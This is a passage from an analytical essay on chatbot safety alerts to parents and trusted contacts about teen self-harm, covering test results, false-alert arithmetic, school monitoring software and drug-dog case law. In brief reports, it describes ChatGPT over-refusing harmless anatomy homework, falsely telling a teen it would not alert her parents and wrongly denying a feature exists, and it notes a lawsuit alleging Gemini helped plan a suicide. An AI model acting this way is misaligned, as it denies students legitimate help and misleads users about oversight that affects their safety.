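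Google's plans are known only from the code of its Android app. Schenck (2026), in *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm*, reported finding the text of a banner for children who use Gemini, Google's chatbot: "Your parent will be notified if Gemini detects chats related to hurting yourself." Google may never release the feature, and had not by November 10, according to TecStudio's *Gemini pode avisar pais se detectar conversa de criança sobre automutilação* (2026).

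| | OpenAI, to parents | OpenAI's Trusted Contact | Meta AI, to parents | Gemini (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Serious concern about self-harm, signs of disordered eating, or an account closed over violence | Talk of suicide that suggests serious danger | A reference to self-harm, even a subtle one | Chats about hurting oneself |
| Recipient | One linked parent or guardian | One adult chosen by the user | Parents who supervise the teenager on Instagram | A parent |
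| Consent | Parent and teenager agree to link accounts; either can unlink | User opts in and contact accepts | Parent opts in to supervision | Banner informs the child; any choice is unknown |
| Warning to the user when a message is flagged | None described | Yes, before human review | None described | Unknown |
| Human review | Yes, though the process may differ for closed accounts | Yes | Yes, for every flagged chat | Unknown |
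| Content | Type of concern | Suicide as the concern | Type of concern, without the teenager's exact message | Unknown |
| Guidance | Support resources | How to help, with a link to advice | Experts' advice on raising the subject | Unknown |
| Disclosure level | 2 | 2 | 2 | Unknown |

*ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment by Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, includes two of OpenAI's emails. In one, OpenAI told the parent it had "recently detected a prompt" from the child that "may be related to suicide or self-harm". The other was about "behaviors that may be associated with disordered eating". A parent could take "a prompt" to mean a single remark, but the tester had by then sent many messages about several kinds of distress.

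The label in the second email is also hard to interpret. For *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, Engadget asked OpenAI which conversations about eating would lead to an alert, and the company replied only that any sign of possible "serious self-harm" could. A father who reads "disordered eating" without knowing the company's rule can't tell whether his daughter mentioned skipping lunch or described fainting after practice.

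There is still a good case for telling the parent. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a professor of psychology, told Engadget that one of the most effective treatments for teenagers with eating disorders relies on parents to help them regain weight. Unless the teenager is in physical danger, the parent's main task is to arrange treatment, which takes longer than a conversation that night. An alert about eating could therefore link to information about specialists, while an alert about self-harm would link to a crisis line.

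Meta's alert leaves out the teenager's exact message, according to The Next Web's *Meta will alert parents to teens’ self-harm chats with its AI* (2026). But parents who supervise an account can also see a list of up to ten topics that the teenager discussed with Meta AI in the previous seven days, as Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask* explains. The teenager can see the same list. A father who had just received an alert would probably check the list next. If it included "dating", he would learn something about Leah that the alert had left out, although neither one quoted her.

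Google has not shown what its message to parents will contain. The banner would at least let Leah know about the alerts before she typed anything. Schenck worries that the banner could also stop teenagers from mentioning self-harm, which would leave parents knowing less than before.

### How Trusted Contact works

OpenAI's alert feature for adults gives users more control than its alerts to parents do. A user who is at least 18, or 19 in South Korea, chooses one adult to receive alerts, and the feature becomes active only if that person accepts an invitation within a week. OpenAI recommends that the two discuss it beforehand.

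Suppose that Leah were ten years older and had chosen a friend, Maya, to receive alerts. When the monitor flags one of Leah's messages, ChatGPT tells her that Maya may hear about it. OpenAI says ChatGPT also encourages her to contact Maya and suggests ways to begin. Trained reviewers then read the conversation, and if they think the danger may be serious, Maya gets a short message. If the warning to Leah does not appear, the conversation does not go to the reviewers, so Maya gets no message.

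The warning could make the alert unnecessary. If Leah texts Maya at 11:45, Maya will learn what Leah wants her to know, in Leah's own words.

The warning also gives Leah time to avoid help. Users can remove their contact at any time, and OpenAI's help page does not explain what happens if they do this between the warning and the end of the review. If Leah were determined to hide a plan, she might use those minutes to remove Maya or to write that it was all a joke.

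OpenAI's sample message tells the contact that the user "discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern". It also says that the contact isn't responsible for keeping the user safe and that the system may have misunderstood. OpenAI's launch announcement describes an alert that mentions self-harm instead. The difference matters because some people hurt themselves without wanting to die, and a contact might call an ambulance after reading "suicide" but not after reading "self-harm".

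The guidance for contacts also covers what to do if the first attempt to help fails. If Maya can't reach Leah, OpenAI advises her to try another way, or to ask another trusted person to check on her. If Leah doesn't want to talk and seems safe, Maya should accept that and let her know she can talk later. The shorter guidance for parents is to ask about the teenager's immediate safety, listen without judgment and help the teenager contact someone they trust, a professional or a helpline.

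ChatGPT can mislead teenagers about the alerts. In September 2026, a Common Sense tester used a 16-year-old's account that was linked to a parent's and had alerts turned on. ChatGPT told the tester that it would not contact her parents. If Leah had received that reply, she might have written the rest of her message believing that no adult would hear about it.

### A feature that few people may know about

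Trusted Contact works only for people who set it up before a crisis, and it can be hard to find. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), Rhitu Chatterjee asked her editor and several other ChatGPT users whether they had received a notice about it, and none had. A colleague who had never used ChatGPT then opened an account and was asked to choose a voice for the chatbot, but she saw no mention of the feature during sign-up.

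When the colleague asked directly about Trusted Contact, ChatGPT replied that it could see no such feature for people with mental health problems and suggested that she was thinking of another app. After Chatterjee corrected it, ChatGPT confirmed that the feature existed and said that users had to turn it on in their settings. OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact did not yet work in voice conversations, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature when someone types about suicidal thoughts.

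These are the experiences of a few people, and OpenAI may since have changed its sign-up process. OpenAI described adoption as good but gave NPR no numbers, so it is unclear how many users have chosen a contact.

The timing of the offer to name a contact probably affects who accepts it. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity, held focus groups with members of its peer support groups for people who have suicidal thoughts or have survived an attempt. Participants wanted to be able to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, told NPR that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others. Someone in that state may refuse to name a friend, even if they would have named one when opening the account.

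### Most test conversations produced no alert

An alert can fail because it arrives too late or not at all, or because of what it contains. Common Sense Media found both kinds of failure when it sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts between July and September 2026. It sent about half of them before and half after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version with extra protections for users aged 13 to 17.

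For a test of the alerts alone, it created more than a dozen free accounts with no history and linked each one to a parent's account. The testers played four teenagers:

- Amara, 14, was considering suicide;
- Priya, 13, was hurting herself;
- Vivian, 17, was severely restricting what she ate;
- Elise, 16, was making herself vomit and hiding it from her family.

Each character talked to ChatGPT for fixed lengths of time, from under five minutes to 45 minutes, and two also talked for an hour. All of the conversations contained explicit disclosures, but none led to an alert.

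Common Sense also monitored the parent's inbox while it tested ChatGPT's responses to prompts about mental health. Child psychiatrists had decided in advance which prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a doctor.

| Test | Accounts | Prompts or length | Alerts received |
|---|---|---|---|
| New accounts | More than a dozen, free | Conversations of up to an hour | None |
| Before ChatGPT for Teens | One registered to a 13-year-old | 990 prompts, 541 of which called for a crisis resource | Two, after three hours and three days |
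| After the launch | Another registered to a 13-year-old | 450 prompts, 251 of which called for a crisis resource | Two, each within the hour |

The 541 prompts led to only two alerts, but not all of the other 539 were missed emergencies. The prompts covered 13 conditions, and some, such as psychosis, are not among the reasons OpenAI gives for alerting a parent. One alert could also reasonably cover a whole evening's conversation. But the policy did cover the conversations about suicide and self-harm, and on the first account these did not produce an alert until hours or days after the first serious disclosure.

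After the launch, OpenAI sent two alerts, one about suicide and self-harm and one about disordered eating. The testers kept writing about both subjects, but OpenAI sent no more alerts about either. A parent who received the first email and heard nothing more might have assumed that the problem had passed.

Common Sense also found long delays in earlier tests in November 2025, when it waited between 24 and more than 48 hours for some alerts and never received others, according to Engadget. OpenAI has since told Engadget that its full-time employees review all flagged content and that it aims to notify parents within an hour of the prompt. The two alerts after the launch met that target, but two are too few to show that OpenAI usually meets it.

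### Why did the new accounts get no alerts?

Common Sense concluded that the alerts depend on an account's history and not only on how serious a message is. If this is right, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework might mention suicide for the first time without triggering an alert. Leah could be in that position, since she had been writing a history essay.

The evidence for this explanation is suggestive but weak. The new accounts were free, whereas the alerts came from paid ones. The new accounts had also been active for a much shorter time, and OpenAI's reviewers may have recognized some of their conversations as tests. One of the emails is dated August 28, three days after the second round of testing began, which left little time to build up a long history unless the testers had already been using the account.

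After reviewing a draft of the assessment, OpenAI offered another explanation, which was that a parent's and a teenager's accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out. Common Sense checked and found that it had linked some of its new accounts for less than three hours and others for longer. It stood by its conclusion, but its assessment does not give the number in each group. If only one or two had been linked for long enough, the waiting period could explain most of the result.

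Testers and parents could not easily have known about the waiting period. An earlier version of OpenAI's help page, *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, does not mention one. The newer version warns that alerts may not work for "up to a few hours" after linking, and Common Sense reports that OpenAI added this requirement after the tests. A father who links the accounts at 9 p.m. because his daughter seemed upset at dinner might get no alert about a message she writes at 11:40.

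A careful reviewer could well have decided not to alert Amara's father, and that might have been the right decision. Her mother was dead, her father was abusive, and she told ChatGPT that he would kill her if it contacted him. She needed someone else to contact, which OpenAI's alerts to parents do not provide. But only about a quarter of the new accounts used her story, and an alert to the linked parent might have helped the others.

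Common Sense compared ChatGPT with mental health apps made for teenagers. When its testers disclosed the same kind of content in those apps, a parent or guardian received a phone call within 15 minutes. Those apps have far fewer users than ChatGPT, and their users presumably expect to discuss mental health, so monitoring them is easier. Still, the calls show that a company can review a disclosure and reach a parent in less than an hour.

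OpenAI also can't alert a parent whose account isn't linked to their teenager's. Josh Golin, who runs the child safety group Fairplay, told Engadget that most parents don't use such controls, partly because companies make them hard to find. A teenager can also unlink the accounts at any time. The parent learns about it, but the safety alerts stop.

### "Recently" could mean an hour or three days ago

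Both alerts that OpenAI sent after the launch used the word "recently", and neither gave the time of the conversation. This is a serious omission for a parent because alerts can arrive late. One alert from before the launch came three days after the first serious disclosure.

Suppose Leah's father gets an email alert on Friday evening about a message she wrote. From the email's timestamp, he can tell only that she wrote the message before the email arrived. If she wrote it an hour ago, he should go to her room. If she wrote it on Tuesday, she has since been to school for three days, and he may already have noticed something and talked to her. He still needs to speak to her, but he can wait for a calm moment, and he should ask about the whole week.

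The time would also help him connect the alert with what he already knows. He might remember that Leah had been crying on Tuesday, or that she had spent the evening rehearsing a play. If he assumed the message was new, he might repeat a conversation they had on Wednesday, and she might think he had not listened.

The missing time made the tests harder to interpret. Common Sense measured the three-hour and three-day delays from the first serious disclosure on the account. If a later message triggered the alert, the true delay was shorter, but the testers could not tell because the emails did not identify a conversation.

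OpenAI could fix this with a phrase as vague as "on Tuesday evening". Adding the time and a sense of urgency would move the alert from level 2 to level 3. Common Sense recommends including the time and "additional details about the conversation". The time is easy to add, but OpenAI would need a reason for each additional detail.

### Subjects that trigger no alert

Policy determines which dangers the alerts cover, and faster delivery or better wording would not change that. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues, 2026) audited this coverage. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin used an AI model to write prompts in the style of a child, and a program revised each prompt up to 15 times to see whether ChatGPT would give an inappropriate answer. People then typed selected prompts into an account set up for a child and watched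 the linked parent's inbox for alerts.

Four of the seven areas tested never produced an alert: invasion of privacy, fraud, hate speech and malware. Physical harm produced alerts most often, and pornography and questions about health sometimes produced them.

The published examples show that alerts are hard to predict. A question about building a large firecracker, presented as a science project, triggered an alert after four minutes. In another conversation, a child who had felt sad for weeks asked about pills. The researchers then changed the question to one about a friend's medication, and the parent got an alert 12 minutes later. A conversation in which a child wanted to find out where a classmate lived did not trigger an alert.

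The lack of alerts in the four areas does not show that OpenAI's system was broken. At launch, OpenAI promised to tell parents about signs that a teenager might be thinking of self-harm, and it had never promised to report fraud or malware. The firecracker example is harder to explain because it is not obviously about self-harm. The audit does not reproduce the alert's wording. If the alert mentioned self-harm, it was probably false, and the parent would have started a worried conversation about the wrong subject.

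Ersoz and colleagues want companies' alerts to cover more areas, or parents to be able to choose the areas. They also suggest that whenever a child sees a safety warning, the parent should get a short summary designed to protect the child's privacy. But they found that ChatGPT often refused to answer harmless educational questions, including some about anatomy for homework, and under their proposal parents could be told about those refusals too. A teenager with an awkward question about puberty would then have a reason to ask a less careful chatbot, and her parents would receive more messages that needed no action.

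The audit has other limits. No real children took part, and the researchers did not ask specialists in child development whether the prompts sounded like ones children would write. They could see only the inbox, so a missing alert might have resulted from OpenAI's policy, a monitor that missed the prompt, or an email that never arrived. They studied one product at one time, before OpenAI added alerts about violence and eating disorders. Real teenagers may write about distress in shorter, odder or more indirect ways than an AI model does, which would probably make their distress harder for a monitor to detect.

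### What do parents do when an alert arrives?

Neither set of tests can show how parents respond to an alert, because the researchers controlled both the teenager's account and the parent's inbox. OpenAI could ask parents, but Common Sense found that the company had published no safety data on individual features that would let outsiders check its claims. Meta has published a total of more than 19,000 referrals to emergency services in a year, but that figure covers posts on Facebook and Instagram and does not measure how parents respond to alerts.

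Golin wants OpenAI to publish how many conversations it flags, how many people review them and how long each review takes. Those figures would help show whether OpenAI can meet its one-hour target. He also suggested introducing the alerts to a small group first and checking whether they improved outcomes for teenagers. John Ackerman, a clinical expert quoted by The Next Web, warned that Meta's alerts could become "lip service" unless parents found them easy to use and they led to real action.

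A lawsuit filed against Google by a North Carolina family in November 2026 gives one account of real recipients. The complaint alleges that Gemini, which their 13-year-old daughter used on a school laptop, helped her plan her suicide. She had exchanged thousands of messages with it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google AI in School Triggered Teen’s Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

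Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026) reports the family's account of how adults found out. In March 2026, the school's monitoring software flagged a document the girl had written and sent a crisis alert, which allowed school staff to intervene. Her mother, who was away from home, logged into the school account and could see what her daughter was writing while the girl's father intervened. According to the complaint, Google's own products never sent an alert.

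If the account is accurate, the alert worked partly because several adults could respond. The mother could also see events as they happened, which no level 2 alert would have let her do. OpenAI lets each teenager link to only one parent. If the linked parent is away from home, the alert has to make clear that somebody should check on the child immediately, so that this parent knows to call the other one.

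## What harm does a false alert do, and does saying less reduce it?

A monitor that is rarely wrong about any one person can still send more false alerts than true ones, because nearly everyone it watches is safe. The harm a false alert does depends partly on what it reveals and partly on what recipients do next.

### One million accounts

Suppose a company monitors the accounts of 1,000,000 teenagers, 1,000 of whom are in danger. The monitor flags 90% of those in danger and 0.5% of the rest. Reviewers read every flagged conversation and send alerts for 90% of the correct flags and 25% of the false ones. These numbers are illustrative.

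| Stage | In danger | Not in danger | Share in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| The monitor flags | 900 | 4,995 | 15% |
| Reviewers send an alert | 810 | 1,249 | 39% |

The monitor wrongly flags only one safe teenager in 200. But there are 999 safe teenagers for each one in danger, so it flags more than five safe teenagers for every one who needs help.

Human review more than doubles the positive predictive value, but reviewers dismiss 90 real cases. The monitor had already missed 100, so the parents of 190 teenagers in danger get no alert. Reviewers also read the private conversations of 4,995 teenagers who are not in danger.

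The share of alerts that are true depends heavily on how rare the danger is. If only 100 teenagers were in danger and the error rates stayed the same, the company would send 81 true alerts and about 1,250 false ones, so only 6% of alerts would be true. In the original example, halving the monitor's rate of false flags would raise that share from 39% to 56%. If the example covers one month, the company would send almost 15,000 false alerts a year.

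### What 1,249 families would learn

| Disclosure level | What the parent learns about a teenager who is in no danger |
|---|---|
| 1. Request to check in | She uses the chatbot, and something she did worried the company |
| 2. Type of concern | The company thinks she may be hurting herself, which is untrue |
| 3. Type, urgency and time | Also when she was online, and that the company thinks the matter can't wait |
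| 4. Summary | Also what she was writing about, in the words of someone who misunderstood it |
| 5. Excerpt | Her own words, and the names of any people in them |

Up to level 3, a false alert mainly gives the teenager's father a false suspicion and reveals very little true information about her. From level 4, it also reveals true information, such as the plot of her short story or the name of the girl who inspired it. Cutting an alert from level 5 to level 2 therefore prevents this exposure, but it does not reduce the suspicion and may make it harder to correct.

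### False alerts in American schools

AI companies have published little about how often their alerts are wrong. The best figures come from American school districts, because reporters can request public records from them. One company, Gaggle, makes software that scans what students write and search for on school accounts and devices. It covers about six million students in roughly 1,500 districts, according to *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), an investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press. Gaggle's employees check each flag before the company alerts a school.

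Even after that check, school officials in Lawrence, Kansas, judged almost two thirds of Gaggle's alerts to be nonissues, according to *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025). Gaggle had alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and more than 200 of the nonissues came from homework. The share that mattered, a little over a third, is close to the 39% in the example. The match is partly a coincidence, since Gaggle also looks for violence, bullying and nudity, and the officials could have been wrong to dismiss some alerts.

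Between October 2023 and October 2024, Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 students in Vancouver, Washington, or about 10% of the district's enrollment. At one arts school, it flagged about one student in four. The false alarms included an essay about the importance of consent and a silly chat between friends. A school monitor that scans every essay and short story can affect a far larger share of people than the monitor in the example, where only 0.2% of accounts lead to an alert.

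Officials in Lawrence say the software has also detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that such software measurably lowers student suicide rates or reduces violence. They cite a 2023 study by RAND, a research institute, which found "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. The harms to students are therefore known mostly from individual cases.

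### What happened to the students

Many false alerts led only to an awkward meeting. In Vancouver, a principal called in a sophomore named Bryn because her short story contained a mildly violent scene. Bryn was glad the school was being careful but thought it "a bit much". One counselor there saw such meetings as a chance to get to know students she had never met.

Police became involved in other students' cases. In Tennessee in 2023, a 13-year-old girl was chatting with classmates who had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When a friend asked about her plans for Thursday, she joked about killing Mexicans. Gaggle's software flagged the message, and police arrested her that morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and her parents could not talk to her until the next day. A court then put her under house arrest for eight weeks,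 sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required a psychological evaluation. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the school had not used the software as he intended and he wished it had treated the joke as "a teachable moment". But a new state law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately.

Alerts about mental health can also bring in the police. In Polk County, Florida, the school safety program received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, which led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations. The figures don't show how many of those students were in real danger. An involuntary examination has no benefit for a student who was never in danger, and Sam Boyd, a lawyer with the Southern Poverty Law Center, said that many children remember it as traumatic.

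Some alerts exposed students' sexuality or gender. Vancouver's school district accidentally gave reporters almost 3,500 student documents with the names left in. Screenshots among them showed that at least six students had potentially been outed to school officials after writing about being gay or transgender or about gender dysphoria. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family. That alert may well have been correct. The harm came from its details or from how the school followed it up, and a false alert with the same details could have done the same harm.

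Durham's pilot also damaged trust between students and teachers. A teacher had promised confidentiality for an assignment on mental health, but Gaggle alerted officials to something private that a student disclosed in it. A classmate said nobody in the room, including the teacher, knew the school was using the software. Surveys had shown that most staff found Gaggle helpful, but the board voted in 2023 to stop using it.

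The accident in Vancouver shows that detailed alerts can also leak. Gaggle had saved a screenshot for each alert, and anyone with the link could open it without a password. After the reporters told Gaggle, it began requiring a login, but only once a link is 72 hours old. It says that school staff who get an alert on their phones at night need to open it quickly. If the alerts had contained only a name and a category, a leak would still have been serious, but strangers could not have read students' poems and diaries.

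Nine current and former students sued the Lawrence district in August 2025. In their complaint, quoted in Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court*, they object to "drag-net searches" of students whom nobody suspects of anything. That objection would apply even to a monitor that made no mistakes. *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026) reports that the district has since replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods. When student journalists asked for records about the switch, the district delayed for months, and a federal judge ordered it to pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees. A jury is due to hear the main case in January 2027.

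### Can the recipient spot the mistake?

A brief false alert gives a parent no details to check. A level 2 alert about Leah would read the same whether she had hurt herself or copied out a song, and her father might imagine something worse than either.

He can ask her, but her answer may not settle the matter, because a girl who was hurting herself might also say it was a song. In the example, 2,059 families receive an alert, and 810 of their teenagers are in danger. Suppose half of those 810 deny being in danger, as do all 1,249 who are safe. Then 405 of the 1,654 who deny it are in danger, or about one in four, so a denial would not reassure a careful parent enough to go back to bed.

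An excerpt could show a reader within seconds that an alert is false if the words are obviously lyrics or homework. In Lawrence, Gaggle's software wrongly detected nudity in photographs by students in a photography class, and the school called the students to the principal's office. The software had already deleted the pictures from their school accounts, but students who had kept copies on their own devices could show that the alert was false. Without those copies, they would have had only their word. But if the pictures had been nudes, sending them to the principal would have seriously violated the students' privacy.

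A short excerpt can also mislead. Anyone who read only the last message from the girl in Tennessee would have seen a threat of mass murder. Her mother thinks the rest of the chat shows it was a stupid joke. To show that context, the alert would have had to include the teasing that came before, and therefore other children's messages.

We can roughly compare the harms of brief and detailed alerts. Suppose an excerpt would let six in ten of the 1,249 parents recognize the mistake at once, and one excerpt in ten contains a secret like Leah's relationship with Sophie. Compared with a level 2 alert, sending excerpts would spare about 750 families a needless fright and expose about 125 teenagers' secrets, or six frights avoided for each secret exposed. I would not accept that exchange if some of those teenagers might lose their homes, but it might be reasonable if the secrets were mostly bad grades.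 A company could estimate both rates by having reviewers reread a sample of old false alerts.

### The drug dog that makes mistakes

In cases about police drug-sniffing dogs, American judges have disagreed about whether revealing a single fact is a small intrusion when that fact may be wrong.

In *United States v. Place* (1983), federal agents in New York took a traveler's luggage so that a dog could sniff it. The U.S. Supreme Court held that 90 minutes was too long to keep the luggage, but that the sniff was not a search under the Constitution. A sniff "discloses only the presence or absence of narcotics", whereas an officer who opened the bag would see everything in it. The judges thought this limited disclosure also spared the owner embarrassment. The same reasoning would favor a level 2 alert, which reveals one category and nothing else from the conversation.

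The U.S. Supreme Court's *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005) applied the rule to cars. While one state trooper wrote Roy Caballes a warning ticket for speeding, another walked a dog around his car. The dog alerted at the trunk, where the officers found marijuana. Six of the eight judges who took part held that the sniff did not violate Caballes' rights, because nobody has a legitimate interest in hiding illegal drugs. Caballes objected that dogs make mistakes. The majority replied that the record contained no evidence for this, and that he had not claimed that a mistaken alert would, by itself, reveal anything private.

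Justice David Souter dissented, calling the infallible dog "a creature of legal fiction". He cited a dog that courts had accepted as reliable although it gave false positives between 7% and 38% of the time, and a study in which the rate in artificial tests ranged from 12.5% to 60%. When a dog is wrong, the police still open the trunk and see whatever private things are in it. Souter therefore treated the sniff as the first step towards a full search and thought that courts should judge it as a search. Later figures from Chicago's suburbs supported his doubts. Reason's *Four-Legged Warrants* reports that the Chicago Tribune examined traffic stops there from 2007 to 2009 and found that police turned up drugs or drug paraphernalia in only 44% of the vehicles to which dogs had alerted. The dogs' defenders blamed some of the false alarms on traces of drugs that were no longer in the car.

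The law professor Michael Dorf thought Souter's argument was beside the point. In *The Supreme Court Upholds Suspicionless Dog Sniffs* (2005), he imagines a dog whose alerts are wrong one time in four. From an alert, the officer learns that there is a 75% chance of drugs, but nothing about the driver's lawful activities. Any private facts come out in the later search, which is a separate event.

Dorf is right about the alert by itself, but a company choosing what to send parents has to consider what they will do next, and Souter's argument is more useful for that. If Leah's father gets a false level 2 alert and merely talks to her, she has lost little. If he searches her phone for proof, he will find the messages to Sophie that the company left out of the alert. A father can usually pick up his daughter's phone whenever he likes, while the police need a legal reason to open a trunk. The company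 could add one more line of advice that reveals nothing about Leah, such as "Talk to her before you look through her things".

An AI gun-detection system at a Maryland school mistook a bag of Doritos in a student's pocket for a firearm, according to UNC Media Hub's *North Carolina public schools debate AI and technological approach to safety*. The false alert led police officers to apprehend the student with their guns drawn and search him. They showed him the picture that had caused the alarm only after they found nothing. The picture might have exposed the mistake sooner if someone had examined it carefully before acting.

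The comparison with dogs understates the intrusion from monitors in some ways. A dog cannot tell its handler what else it smelled in the car, but a company's reviewers can read the rest of Leah's conversation. Leah also has a right to keep her self-harm private, so even an accurate alert reveals something that deserves protection. The majority in *Caballes* made a similar distinction when it noted that using a thermal imaging device on a home counts as a search because the device can detect lawful activity, such as someone taking a bath.

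False alerts are also harder to count than Souter's figures suggest. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the court pointed out that a search may fail to find drugs that are well hidden, so some alerts that seem false are true. A dog's misses rarely show up, because police usually don't search a car when the dog doesn't alert. UNC School of Government's *Alert by a Trained or Certified Drug Dog Normally Provides Probable Cause* explains that the judges considered controlled tests a better measure of a dog's reliability. The figures from Lawrence have the same weakness. A student who convincingly denied a real problem would count as a nonissue, and a student the software never flagged would not appear in the data.

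### When alerts are often wrong, people stop responding

False alerts can also harm people who are in danger, because recipients learn to ignore true alerts. Researchers have mostly studied this in medicine, where software interrupts doctors and nurses with warnings about drugs and reminders about overdue care. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts.

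Ancker and colleagues analyzed more than 1.2 million reminders sent to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. They were a further 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats, meaning reminders they had already received about the same patient that year. But responses to six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. Clinicians therefore seem to tire of getting too many alerts, especially uninformative ones, rather than of seeing a familiar alert. The study did not measure false alerts directly. It used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts because the researchers could not check a million reminders by hand.

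Research on wearable monitors for hospital patients links false alarms to fatigue more directly. In the review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, 30 of the 48 studies that examined alerting found mainly negative effects. Frequent false alarms were associated with slower or weaker responses, and some hospitals switched alarms off or avoided them because nurses had experienced fatigue before. Override rates alone would be weaker evidence. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* notes that a clinician may override an alert because it is a duplicate or for a good medical reason.

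People who design alerts and people who receive them tend to want different things. Khan and Schnipper (2026) interviewed 22 people at a Boston hospital for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*. Committee members who decided on alerts feared that someone would miss a danger, and one described a strong tendency to think that "over alerting is better than under alerting". An information systems specialist considered an alert very good if clinicians accepted it even 20% of the time. The clinicians complained of fatigue but said they could tolerate false positives when the danger was serious. The researchers interviewed only 15 of the more than 400 clinicians they invited, and those 15 may have had stronger opinions than the rest.

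School staff are in a similar position to those clinicians. The Lawrence district received nearly 190 alerts within weeks of introducing Gaggle, many of them outside school hours, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has inundated district*. The superintendent admitted that staff were unprepared and overwhelmed.

Most parents will receive too few alerts to become tired of them. But a teenager who writes horror stories or sad songs can set off the monitor repeatedly. If Leah's father had already received three alerts about her play, he might not open the fourth, which could be about Leah herself. Shortening the alerts would not help him and might make things worse. Ancker and colleagues attribute one kind of alert fatigue to having too little time or attention to separate relevant alerts from irrelevant ones. A one-line alert takes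 seconds to read, but he would have to question his daughter each time to find out whether it was about the play. A note that the passage may be fiction would save him much of that effort.

### Alerting when in doubt

OpenAI and Meta both accept false alerts so that they miss fewer teenagers in danger. OpenAI, whose reviewers look for signs of "acute distress", wants parents to have the chance to step in. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* calls alerting in ambiguous cases "the right starting point" and says the company will keep checking whether it has set the threshold correctly. Larry Magid, who runs the online safety group ConnectSafely, supported Meta's decision. He believes that teenagers have a right to privacy but that parents need to know if their child may be at risk.

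Telling reviewers to send an alert whenever they are unsure makes most sense when alerts are short, because a mistake then exposes less. But the average ratio of false to true alerts understates how many false alerts this policy adds for each extra true one. In the example, the company sends about 1.5 false alerts for each true one. Suppose that under the policy its reviewers pass 98% of the true cases and 50% of the false ones. True alerts rise from 810 to 882, and false alerts from 1,249 to about 2,498. The company reaches 72 more teenagers in danger but sends about 17 extra false alerts for each of them, and the positive predictive value falls to 26%.

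Whether 17 false alerts are too many depends on how parents respond and how serious the extra cases are. In the loss table for parents, a needless talk had a loss of 1, ignoring distress 10 and ignoring imminent danger 100. By those numbers, 17 needless talks are worth it to reach a teenager in imminent danger but not one who is only distressed. If all 17 parents rushed to an emergency department, at a loss of 5 each, the total would be about 87, and the alerts would only narrowly be worth it even to reach a teenager in imminent danger. Any lasting loss of trust between the teenagers and their parents, which the table leaves out, would narrow the margin further.

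### Do teenagers stop confiding?

The most serious objection to alerting in doubtful cases is that teenagers may stop writing about their problems, leaving the monitor nothing to detect. The specialists Yu and colleagues interviewed shared this worry. The researchers argue that young people need confidential support with exceptions for emergencies, which is roughly how counselors work.

Accounts from schools give some support to this. After Zoe Reiland, a student in Owasso, Oklahoma, learned about Gaggle, she stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period. "I was too scared to be curious," she told Bryan and Lurye. A counselor in Vancouver found Gaggle good at catching suicide and self-harm but said that students found ways around it once they knew it was flagging them.

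A few students may do the opposite. In a district near Seattle, a middle school student who may have been a trafficking victim knew that a staff member was reading what they wrote, and used the monitored account to communicate with the school. The former superintendent saw this as a request for help. The thousands of intimate documents from Vancouver are weaker evidence that monitoring doesn't silence people, because many of the writers may not have known about it. A Florida education lawyer told Lurye that students who think they are chatting privately often don't realize that software is monitoring them.

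None of these accounts shows how many teenagers stop confiding. In the example, the "when unsure, send" rule would lose its advantage if the extra false alerts led just over 8% of the teenagers in danger to stop writing about it. The company reaches 882 of the 1,000 teenagers in danger under that rule and 810 under the stricter one, so a loss of that size would bring the total below 810. Those who stopped would also miss the crisis lines that the chatbot suggests.

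A shorter alert would not have reassured Zoe, who was afraid of being called into the office at all. Leah might be easier to reassure, because she most wants to keep Sophie secret. If the company told her in advance that an alert could mention self-harm but would never quote her or name anyone else, she might go on typing. If it told her only that her parents "may be notified", she would have to guess what they would read, and would probably assume they would read everything.

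## How can details be held back until they are needed?

A company that tells Leah in advance what her father could read can still use staged disclosure during the night, sending little at first and more only when the case meets a condition the company has published. OpenAI's Trusted Contact has stages before an alert (the warning to the user and the human review) but none afterwards.

### From the lock screen to Leah's own words

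Suppose a reviewer confirms the danger at ten past midnight. The hypothetical plan below has five steps, and many parents would need only the first two.

| Step | What her father gets | Who releases it | What the company logs | What Leah learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock screen | "Important message about your family account. Please open it now." | The reviewer who confirmed the case | When the message arrived and when he opened it | That he is getting an alert, and the full wording |
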